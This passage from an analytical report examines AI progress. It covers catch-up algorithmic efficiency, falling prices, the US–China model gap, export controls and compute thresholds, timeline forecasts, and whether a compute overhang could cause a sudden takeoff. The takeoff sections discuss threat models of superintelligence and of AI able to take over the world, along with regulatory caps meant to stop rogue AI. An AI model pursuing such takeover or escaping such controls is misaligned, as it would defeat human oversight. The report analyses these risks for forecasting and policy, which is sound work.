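The estimates of algorithmic progress earlier in the report mostly concern the frontier. Followers care more about how fast the compute needed to match a level already reached falls each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that had reached each level of a combined benchmark index with the least training compute. From 2023 to 2025, the median fall across levels was about 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to levels with better data was about 60-fold.

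Depending on which of those rates holds, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's training compute could match today's best model in a year or eight months. At the 2.8-fold rate in the convergence argument, it would need 2.7 years.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, objected that two outliers, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were the main cause of the result. He argued that their developers had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with an unusually small fraction of that compute. The analyst repeated the calculation without them and got 44 instead of 60, with the median still at 16. Shah then withdrew the claim that these models were the main cause, but he still thought the estimate was too high, partly because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. The rates at individual levels also ranged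 from about 2 to 30,000 a year, a sign that the method is unreliable. Shah still agreed that threefold was too low, and he predicted that the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

The price of using a model with a given level of performance has also been falling about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Other estimates vary, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of about 3-fold and 25-fold on two sets of mathematics problems.

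The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the initial rate, the price drops by almost 90% in six months. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first firm to reach a level can briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology bring the price down. A reader, Nils H. Lehr, noted that investors' willingness to fund losses may also have lowered prices.

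Some of these savings come from the leaders' own models. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) argues that this makes open models less of a threat than they seem. Byrnes thinks most efficiency gains come from distilling large models into small ones, which the developer of a large model can do before anyone else. Cheaper AI therefore does not always mean followers are catching up.

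Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. ChinaTalk would add about two months to that gap because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

Followers can also lose ground quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A recent change in how the index works explains some of that gap. The article says Chinese models' lag could grow from between three and six months to as much as nine, as American companies crack down on distillation and the US government restricts access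 to chips.

All these figures measure what scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls the backward-looking gap, the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level. If the frontier stopped moving, this gap could stay at six months right up until followers reached the frontier.

### Two early predictions

In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer wrote "We have no moat" and said that OpenAI had none either. Volunteers were adapting LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights had leaked, for as little as $100. The engineer argued that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good.

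In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra (2024) warned that market forces could concentrate the AI market in a few firms, even though competition was fierce when they wrote. They pointed to economies of scale, because training a model is expensive but serving one more customer is cheap, and economies of scope, because the same model can do many kinds of work.

The memo was right that any fixed level of ability soon becomes cheap or free. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East, "I do think the moat is shrinking." But OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than the companies that give their models away, so the memo was wrong about what customers would pay for. The strongest open models also come from well-funded companies with large clusters of chips, and few volunteers could train one.

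Korinek and Vipra's warning about market concentration has held up better for revenue than for technology. A small group of companies earns most of the money, but the lead among them changes often and no firm has taken over the market. A ceiling would weaken the part of their argument that rests on training costs. If those costs fell 16-fold a year, a model that cost $1 billion to train could be reproduced a year later for about $60 million. Today it would be out of date by then, but at a ceiling it would still be as good as any other. The advantages of serving many customers and owning the data centres would remain.

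### Export controls and compute thresholds

Governments use compute to influence AI development because chips are easier to count than ideas. US export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and recent rules have also made it harder for them to rent chips elsewhere in Asia. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has delayed releases as a result, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware.

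According to IFP's figures, each doubling of the American advantage in compute adds about three months to the lead, before accounting for distillation. Ending distillation would add 6.5 months, as much as quadrupling the compute advantage. Chip controls alone are therefore an inefficient way to widen the gap while followers can still learn from American models.

If scaling returns hit a ceiling, chip export controls could not keep Chinese models worse for long, but they would still slow China's experiments and limit how widely it could use AI. A country with an equally good model but a sixteenth of the chips could run only about a sixteenth as many copies.

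Amodei wants to keep the lead as large as possible so that American companies can slow down for safety without falling behind. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

Better methods more directly weaken compute thresholds, which apply rules to models trained with more than a set number of operations. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Most of its 2026 models fall below that threshold, and McCandlish now says such a threshold can miss capable models. He says it also left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)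 reports an objection from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, that Anthropic's draft bill, which uses the lower threshold, would eventually cover much smaller companies.

Lowering the threshold helps only for a limited time. If methods improve sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. At the 16-fold rate for followers, the same drop takes ten months. If a ceiling flattened returns beyond 10^26 FLOP, a threshold there would also identify the most expensive models rather than the most capable ones.

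International agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters face the same difficulty. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, fears that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train dangerous models, if they aren't already. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, though both assumptions are guesses.

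Some proposals would instead regulate the compute that companies use for research. 80,000 Hours' *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes a recommendation to let the state cap how much compute a company may devote to AI systems doing AI research. Such a cap would still matter if larger training runs brought little benefit, but regulators would have to know how a company used its chips as well as how many it had.

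## How a ceiling moves timeline forecasts

Nearly every quantitative forecast of advanced AI relies on compute, even when its chart shows only test scores and dates. A shortage of chips or money would slow the growth of effective compute, and anyone could calculate how far that pushes back the forecast date. That calculation no longer works if known methods stop turning effective compute into ability.

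### How forecasters use compute

One approach is to estimate how much compute advanced AI requires and then work out when developers will have that much. Early versions based the estimate on the human brain. In 1988 Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second and predicted human-level AI by 2010, a date he later changed to 2040. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain. She also estimated how fast methods would improve and converted that into equivalent increases in compute. Her median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario.

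Forecasts of this kind are very sensitive to growth rates. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which also starts from a compute requirement, gave 2040 when he built it. Compute and methods then grew faster than he had expected, and with the newer figures it gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Slower growth would make the date later. But if ability levels off below the milestone, no amount of effective compute would be enough to reach it, which contradicts these models' assumption that some finite amount is.

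The other approach is to extend a trend in what AI can do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a simple example. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, and eight doublings would take it to about 167 hours, a month of full-time work. At one doubling every 218 days, that would take 4.8 years from o1's release, until late 2029. The doubling time matters far more than the starting point. Doubling o1's starting horizon would make the forecast date seven months earlier, while halving the doubling time would make it 2.4 years earlier.

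This calculation doesn't include compute, but compute helped produce the trend. METR expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, and extra investment in methods to make up part of the loss.

The AI Futures Model combines the two approaches. It extends the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" needs, meaning an AI that a leading developer would rather keep than all its human programmers. It then projects compute, staff and methods to estimate when a developer will have that much. The December 2025 version put a similar milestone about five years later than the same group's previous model did. About one year of that difference came from projecting slower growth in compute and staff, and another from treating compute for experiments as an input to research.

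The model's only explicit ceiling comes at the end, when self-improving AI approaches the limits of intelligence. Before the automated coder arrives, the closest thing to a ceiling is a parameter for whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that this parameter alone could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. Past data do little to settle its value, since a trend can look straight until it bends. METR's alternative model has 8 parameters instead of 33, but that does not solve this problem.

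### A milestone five years away

Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year and better methods multiply its value by six. Effective compute then grows 24-fold a year, so a milestone five years away requires 24^5, or about 8 million, times today's effective compute. If R is that multiple, g is the yearly growth in compute and m is the yearly gain from methods, the wait is:

years = ln R / (ln g + ln m)

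The logarithm of effective compute measures the pace of progress here, so each tenfold increase counts as an equal step.

| What happens | Compute growth per year | Gain from methods per year | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both trends continue | 4 times | 6 times | 5 years |
| Only better chips add compute | 1.4 times | 6 times | 7.5 years |
| Compute stops growing | none | 6 times | 8.9 years |
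| Compute growth slows and methods slow in proportion | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 20.6 years |
| Compute stops growing, but AI doubles the pace of methods | none | 36 times | 4.4 years |

Doubling the pace of methods means fitting two years' gains into one, which turns a factor of 6 into 36.

Compute growth is the same in the second and fourth rows, but the waits differ by 13 years. Forecasters who agree about the supply of chips can therefore disagree about the date if they disagree about whether researchers need ever more chips to find new methods. The estimate of past progress in methods also matters, but less. If the milestone is 5 years away on current trends, a complete stop in compute growth moves it to 8 years away if methods have been giving a tenfold gain each year, and to almost 12 if they have been giving a 2.8-fold gain.

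The delay also depends on when the slowdown starts. If compute keeps quadrupling each year for three years and then slows to 1.4 times a year, the wait is 6 years if methods are unaffected and about 11 if they slow in proportion. A milestone less than three years away is not delayed.

This calculation no longer works if there is a true ceiling. Suppose that ability stops rising at a million times today's effective compute, short of the 8 million the milestone needs. On current trends, developers would reach the ceiling after 4.3 years, and adding chips or finding more multipliers would not get them to the milestone. Progress would look on schedule for the first four years. Researchers would then need a method with a different scaling curve, and the formula can't be used to predict when they would find one.

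### Time horizons when compute slows

The fourth row of the table resembles a published forecast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what METR's trend would look like if compute grew more slowly. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that methods improve at a rate set by experiment compute, with new ideas possibly getting harder to find. When experiment compute grows steadily, the growth rate of methods settles at a fixed proportion of it. From 2019 to 2025 both compute and the time horizon grew at roughly constant rates, which in this model is possible only if the horizon rises as a power of effective compute. The result is:

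growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

All growth rates are logarithmic. The exponent γ describes how the horizon responds to effective compute, and r describes how strongly growth in experiment compute speeds up progress in methods. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, so ten times the effective compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long. For r, they cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI. With these figures, a fourfold yearly increase in compute doubles the horizon about every seven months, close to the trend METR had observed. If compute only doubled each year, the horizon would double every 14 months.

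To test the power law, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with a similar slope in both families. The line flattened slightly at the top, perhaps partly because the larger models were trained on too little text for their size, and adjusting for this improved the fit. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families, and for most of these models the researchers inferred the horizon from other benchmarks instead of measuring it.

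They then applied the relationship to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which grows at about the historical rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. Under that projection, AI that succeeds half the time on one-month tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. It is longer because a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so more of the growth needed to reach one month has to happen after the slowdown.

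The delays grow if returns to compute also diminish faster than under a power law. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that bends slightly downwards, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. This curve is the closest their forecast comes to a ceiling.

The main weakness is the assumption that only compute drives research. Including human labour makes surprisingly little difference, because OpenAI's staff had been growing much more slowly than its compute. When Whitfill and colleagues included it, halving compute growth cut the growth of the horizon by 45% instead of 50%. But they also assume that AI doesn't speed up research by doing the work itself, so their forecast applies only until it does.

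### Why compute growth might slow

OpenAI's projection is one reason to expect a slowdown around 2028. In 2025 Epoch AI gave a more general reason, that larger projects take longer. A developer can rent chips worth up to about $30 million almost immediately, while buying up to $1 billion worth takes around half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one or two years to build. A $300 billion investment would probably require new chip factories, which take four or five years.

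Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would push this back to around 2035.

Lead times matter because investors don't know what the next increase in scale will earn. If they were certain, they could order a thousand times as much compute at once and wait. But Sam Altman's attempt to raise $7 trillion in early 2024 met with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to scale up about tenfold at a time, releasing products and checking the returns before they commit to the next step. As each step takes longer to build, investors wait longer to learn whether it was profitable.

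A ceiling on what models can do would therefore also tend to slow the growth of compute. If a model trained with ten times the compute earned little more than its predecessor, investors would have less reason to fund the next one. Developers would then have fewer chips than planned for experiments, so they might find new methods more slowly. That could turn a delay of two or three years into one of fifteen. The effect might take a while to appear, because revenue can keep growing as more businesses adopt existing models, even after models stop improving.

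So far, revenue has encouraged investors to continue. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. They had reached $100 billion a year by July, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The two companies' compute spending has not slowed.

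Epoch AI also gave reasons lead times might matter less than it expected. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, rather than the more usual one or two years, and governments could speed up construction further. Developers can also keep increasing the size of training runs for a year or two after growth in their total compute slows, by diverting chips from other uses. That would hide the slowdown from anyone who looked only at the largest models.

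### Waiting for ideas

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever argued that an age of research had replaced the age of scaling. During the age of scaling, a developer could be fairly sure that a larger version of a known recipe would be better, so it could roughly plan its progress from its budget. If Sutskever is right, the next large gains depend on recipes that nobody has found yet.

The slow scenario in an earlier forum post, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, describes such a world. In it, larger models bring smaller gains, and reasoning models do well only on well-defined problems with clear answers. Further progress requires breakthroughs as important as the transformer, and these come only once every few years. By 2035 AI is about as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but it has not transformed the economy. The post's fast scenario requires at least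 one major breakthrough a year, and even then AI that can replace people in almost all work does not arrive before the end of 2028.

Breakthroughs are much harder to schedule than data centres. Suppose they arrive at random, one every three years on average, and advanced AI needs three of them. The average wait is nine years, but there is a 10% chance that all three arrive within 3.3 years and a 10% chance that they take more than 16. Nobody knows how many breakthroughs are needed either. The median wait is about two years if one is enough and eight if it takes three.

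Slower growth also turns the same uncertainty about compute requirements into a wider range of plausible dates. Suppose a forecaster has underestimated the effective compute a milestone needs by a factor of 1,000. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, the milestone arrives 2.2 years later than forecast. If compute stops growing and methods keep improving sixfold a year, it arrives 3.9 years late, and at the growth rate in the fourth row of the table, it arrives 9 years late. The range of dates in that last case is four times as wide as in the first.

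Even a small chance of a ceiling can push back the late end of a forecast without changing the median. Suppose there is an 80% chance that known methods reach a milestone in five years, and a 20% chance that they stall at that point and researchers then need the three breakthroughs described above. The median forecast is still five years, but the date by which success is 90% likely moves from 5 years away to 13.

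Real forecasts are lopsided in this way. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the makers of the AI Futures Model each gave dates for the automated coder, assuming that developers go as fast as technically possible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
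| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates differ by five months and the late ones by forty years. A forecaster who thinks today's approach may lack something essential should have a long tail like Lifland's. In December 2025, though, he gave data shortages and unnoticed mistakes in the model as his reasons for later dates.

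Kokotajlo dismissed most claims about limits at the time, since developers had overcome one supposed barrier after another. The two he took more seriously were that models learn little from experience after training and that they need far more data than people do. But he doubted that developers had to solve either problem before AI could speed up research dramatically. If he is right, AI could help find the missing ideas, and the need for them would delay advanced AI much less than it would if they arrived at random, as assumed above.

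### The record since 2024

Progress sped up in the years when many forecasters expected a slowdown. Epoch AI found that growth became 90% faster on its Capabilities Index from April 2024 and 40% faster on METR's time horizon from October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a later forum post, used METR's revised tasks and found a larger change. Before 2024, horizons had been growing about threefold a year. They were now growing about tenfold a year, doubling every three and a half months.

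The speedup may be limited to some kinds of tasks. Three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, which tests machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though data from before reasoning models were scarce. Several accelerating curves fitted the other three about equally well, so the data were not enough to determine a growth rate to extrapolate.

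Many people expected the faster trend to be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* argued that developers had gained a one-off boost by scaling up reinforcement learning, and that the boost would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of their compute. Ord had drawn a similar conclusion from the poor returns to reinforcement learning. In December 2025 Kokotajlo also thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two. If the old trend returned after two fast years, models' time horizons would still be about ten times as long as without the speed-up, equivalent to two extra years of progress.

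The fast trend continued into 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed from October 2025, with a METR 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times for the speedup.

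This counts against a strict reading of Whitfill's formula. If the time horizon always grew in proportion to compute, its pace could double only if compute grew much faster than before, and Anthropic's training compute did not. But compute grew quickly throughout, so the record does not show what would happen if that growth slowed. Whitfill and colleagues predict delays only from around 2028.

The evidence for Sutskever's claim of an age of research is also mixed. Kaplan's account that better methods brought most of Anthropic's recent gains seems to fit the claim. But pretraining has also improved again, and progress has been faster and steadier than we would expect if it depended on rare breakthroughs. Research can produce many moderate improvements in quick succession, and these are easier to forecast than a breakthrough as large as the transformer.

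Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and only slightly. In August 2025, Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected models to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April.

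The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. But in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. He often placed his forecast halfway between the old trend and the faster one, because in early 2025 it was unclear which would last. He also misread low scores. When a model moves from 2% to 4% on a test, the same amount of further progress takes it to roughly 8%, not 6%. A forecaster who expects equal gains in percentage points will mistake low scores on a hard test for a barrier to progress.

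Shorter-range forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, models scored 72.6% against a prediction of 60%. The only large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where models scored 20 percentage points higher than predicted. The forecasters who looked worst in Todd's comparison were often predicting further ahead, which gave them more time to be wrong about the trend.

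Aggressive forecasts were also partly wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as in their AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. Many readers had considered the scenario extreme, but it overestimated the pace of progress by less than most other forecasts underestimated it.

The newest forecasts put important milestones before the expected slowdown in compute. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their model had given less than a 4% chance to the amount of AI-driven acceleration that METR's findings imply, so they are relying on a model that has just made a large error. A chip shortage in 2028 would come too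 late to delay a milestone reached in 2027. But if the forecast is several years too early, the slowdown could start first and make the remaining wait much longer.

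## Whether a late discovery would cause a sudden jump

If known methods stalled short of advanced AI, companies might keep building data centres for years while researchers looked for a better method. The resulting compute overhang is the main reason to think a ceiling on scaling could end in a sudden jump.

### The argument from compute overhang

The argument has five premises:

- Known methods stop turning extra compute into ability.
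- By then developers have a great deal of compute, which they can quickly move from one use to another.
- Somebody finds a better method.
- The new method needs only a small part of that compute to match the best existing models.
- It keeps improving when developers give it the rest.

If all five hold, ability jumps as soon as a developer scales up the new method, because nobody has to wait for more chips. The size of the overhang is:

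overhang = compute available for training / compute the new method needs to match the best existing model

Suppose a firm can spend 10^27 FLOP on a 100-day training run, and its researchers find a method that matches the best existing model with 10^24 FLOP. The overhang is a factor of 1,000. On the same chips, the matching run takes 2.4 hours. A full 100-day run with the new method could then give the firm a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute. Without an overhang, a firm whose compute grew fourfold a year would need five years to get the same increase.

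The value of a thousandfold increase depends on the new method. With existing methods, it would make the time horizon about 23 times as long by Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, turning 16 hours into about nine working weeks. A method with a steeper scaling curve would lengthen it more.

The firm could also run the finished model on those chips, which perform about 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives 10^15 operations a second as a standard estimate for the human brain. If the new AI needed as many operations as a brain, the firm could run about 116,000 copies at once.

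### Byrnes on brain-like AI

Byrnes (2025) describes an extreme version of this scenario in *Foom & Doom 1*. "Foom" is an old nickname for a takeoff that lasts days, weeks or months. Byrnes thinks that large language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them, and that a very different algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, eventually will.

Byrnes infers from the human brain that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which nobody has found and which language models lack. The human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body, so the brain's way of learning cannot be enormously complicated. Evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets.

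Byrnes guesses that training such an AI would take a thousandth of the compute used for the largest language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so this AI would take about 2 × 10^22. A firm able to use 10^27 FLOP would have 50,000 times as much compute as it needed. It would hardly need this overhang, because Byrnes expects a single gaming graphics card to be roughly enough, which would let tens of thousands of groups around the world train the system.

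He also expects very little warning. Once the new method does anything impressive, he thinks superintelligence will be at most 30 person-years of research away, while the AI 2027 scenario implies millions. He thinks this research will take two years at most, and he does not rule out a single training run that goes from that point to superintelligence within a week. AI systems that do AI research could shorten the period further, but his argument does not depend on them.

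The lack of warning comes from how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models imitate human text, so they become useful long before they can match human experts. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing itself. Until it was nearly finished, it would do worse than the language models already on the market, so few people would pay attention to it. On this view, good existing models make a takeoff look more sudden because they raise the standard a new method must meet to get noticed.

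Byrnes gives no argument in the post for his claim about language models or his compute figure, and progress since then has weakened part of his case. He thought that imitation naturally limited these models to existing human knowledge, and that reinforcement learning on checkable problems would not get them to superintelligence. The AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem went beyond existing knowledge. But his test was whether an AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Success in mathematics does not settle whether an AI could do that, because no proof checker can verify the answer to such a task.

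### The case for a gradual takeoff

The best-known argument against a sudden jump comes from *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would still be extremely valuable. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, half that sum should have been enough six months earlier to train a weaker one that could still transform it. Its builder would have had six months of enormous profits. Very powerful AI should therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed.

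Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% today, so even his slow takeoff would be very fast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Economic history gives his view some support. Davidson calls a takeoff fast if one doubling of world output takes no more than a quarter as long as the doubling before it. In the figures he uses, the largest drop in doubling time since 1100 came in the nineteenth century, when it fell from 223 years to 83, a factor of 2.7. It may have fallen by a factor of more than four around the invention of agriculture.

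Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long predicted a sudden takeoff, argued that an earlier system can contain almost all of the technology and have almost none of the effect. His examples were Bitcoin, which had no forerunner with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but did not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution was never trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas AI developers try to make every model useful.

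Nuclear reactors, another of Yudkowsky's examples, show how a threshold can turn a small improvement into a large effect. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction has almost died out after 10,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times the size of the last, the number of neutrons has grown about 22,000-fold.

Christiano's argument about profits is strongest when money limits progress. If the limit is instead a missing algorithm, investors cannot buy a partial version early. His argument could still hold if the new method is discovered in pieces. Evolution built the brain through small changes that each had to be useful, which suggests that partial versions of its algorithm also work. But researchers copying the finished design may add its parts in a different order and see no benefit until the last one is in place. Similarly, the steam engine evolved from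 cruder working machines, but a part-by-part copy of a modern one may not run until it is complete.

### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) assumes that ability rises continuously with training compute and better algorithms. He measures takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them, weighting each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. An AI counts as able to do a task only if organisations could profitably adapt their work to use it within a year.

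The effective FLOP gap is the extra effective compute needed to train the second AI rather than the first. If the gap is G and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the takeoff lasts:

years = ln G / ln g

The next table gives Davidson's tentative estimates. Its last column applies his figures to the overhang of 1,000. That column assumes known methods stall when AI can do 20% of tasks and a new method then delivers the thousandfold increase at once.

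| Estimate | Effective FLOP gap | Yearly growth in effective compute | Takeoff without a ceiling | Time left after a thousandfold jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive | 10 times | 100 times | 6 months | None |
| Median | 3,000 times | 20 times | About 3 years | About 5 months |
| Conservative | 100 million times | 3 times | 16 years | 10 years |

On the median estimate, the overhang shortens takeoff from three years to about eight months, including the 100-day training run. With the conservative gap, a decade of ordinary progress still remains. So the same overhang can cause a sudden takeoff or only a large one-off improvement, depending on how much harder the last tasks are than the early ones.

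Davidson's model cannot be used to estimate how likely a sudden jump is, because it includes no ceiling and no late discovery. Scott Alexander's summary, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, contrasts the model with a world in which one key insight turns pattern-matchers into truly intelligent systems. The model's gradual takeoff follows largely from its assumption that no such insight is missing.

Economic effects could also come later than the abilities. Davidson notes that regulation, safety concerns and shortages of physical equipment could spread these effects over decades even if AI improved suddenly. If the delays got shorter as AI became more capable, which they might, the effects would build up over a shorter period than the abilities did.

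### How well new methods work at first

The overhang is large only if an early version of the new method is already efficient. One critic of Byrnes expects early brain-like systems to be inefficient. They might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and researchers would then need years to remove the inefficiencies. In that case, a developer with a huge cluster would train a useful system more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

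In the earlier example, a method that at first needed 10^27 FLOP to match existing models would have no overhang. If researchers improved its efficiency sixfold a year, they would take almost four years to bring the requirement down to 10^24 FLOP, and the gains would arrive gradually over that time.

Firms rarely use 10^27 FLOP on an unproven idea. Researchers test new methods in small runs, so they may overlook one that works only with a lot of compute until somebody makes it more efficient. By then, firms would have an overhang of compute beyond what the method needs. This makes a jump more likely than the typical inefficiency of new methods would suggest.

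In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale. If the same trend held for smaller runs, the two designs would be equal at about 10^13 FLOP. The transformer was therefore good from early on, but much of its value came years later because the necessary compute did not yet exist. GPT-4 used about 200,000 times as much compute as a state-of-the-art training run in 2017.

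Byrnes makes a related point about the five years between the first large language models and GPT-4. Developers spent much of that time building data centres and training engineers, and a later method could use both from the start. The transformer's gradual rise is therefore weak evidence about a discovery made with an overhang. It is better evidence that a simple method need not develop quickly. The critic points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers still needed years to get from that core to today's systems.

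Reasoning models are a closer match because developers already had the compute. OpenAI's o1 scored almost 13 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had six months earlier. At the 6 points a year typical of non-reasoning models, that gain would have taken about two years.

Before reasoning models, reinforcement learning had used so little compute that there was an overhang of about a hundredfold in that stage of training. The result was a modest jump and then faster growth, visible from one release to the next. As Christiano would expect, a cheaper and weaker version, o1-preview, came first, though only three months before o1. However, these models were built on strong language models already in wide use, so they are weak evidence about a method that starts from nothing.

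### How far the spare compute would go

The game of Go offers some evidence about how quickly a self-taught system can pass human experts. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to better than the best. By hour 40 it had used less than three times as much compute as it had by hour 15.

From this and similar results, Byrnes's critic estimates that going from a skilled human to far beyond the best takes 30 to 300 times the compute in Go, which a thousandfold overhang would cover. For AI that does general intellectual work, the critic expects each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability at the level of top experts. A strongly superhuman system is about 5.5 standard deviations above a skilled human, so reaching it would take roughly 38,000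 times the compute. A thousandfold overhang would then cover about two-thirds of the distance, and the rest would require more chips or better methods. The rate of improvement can't be measured for a method that doesn't exist yet, and a small change in it would greatly change the compute required.

### Whether the compute is really spare

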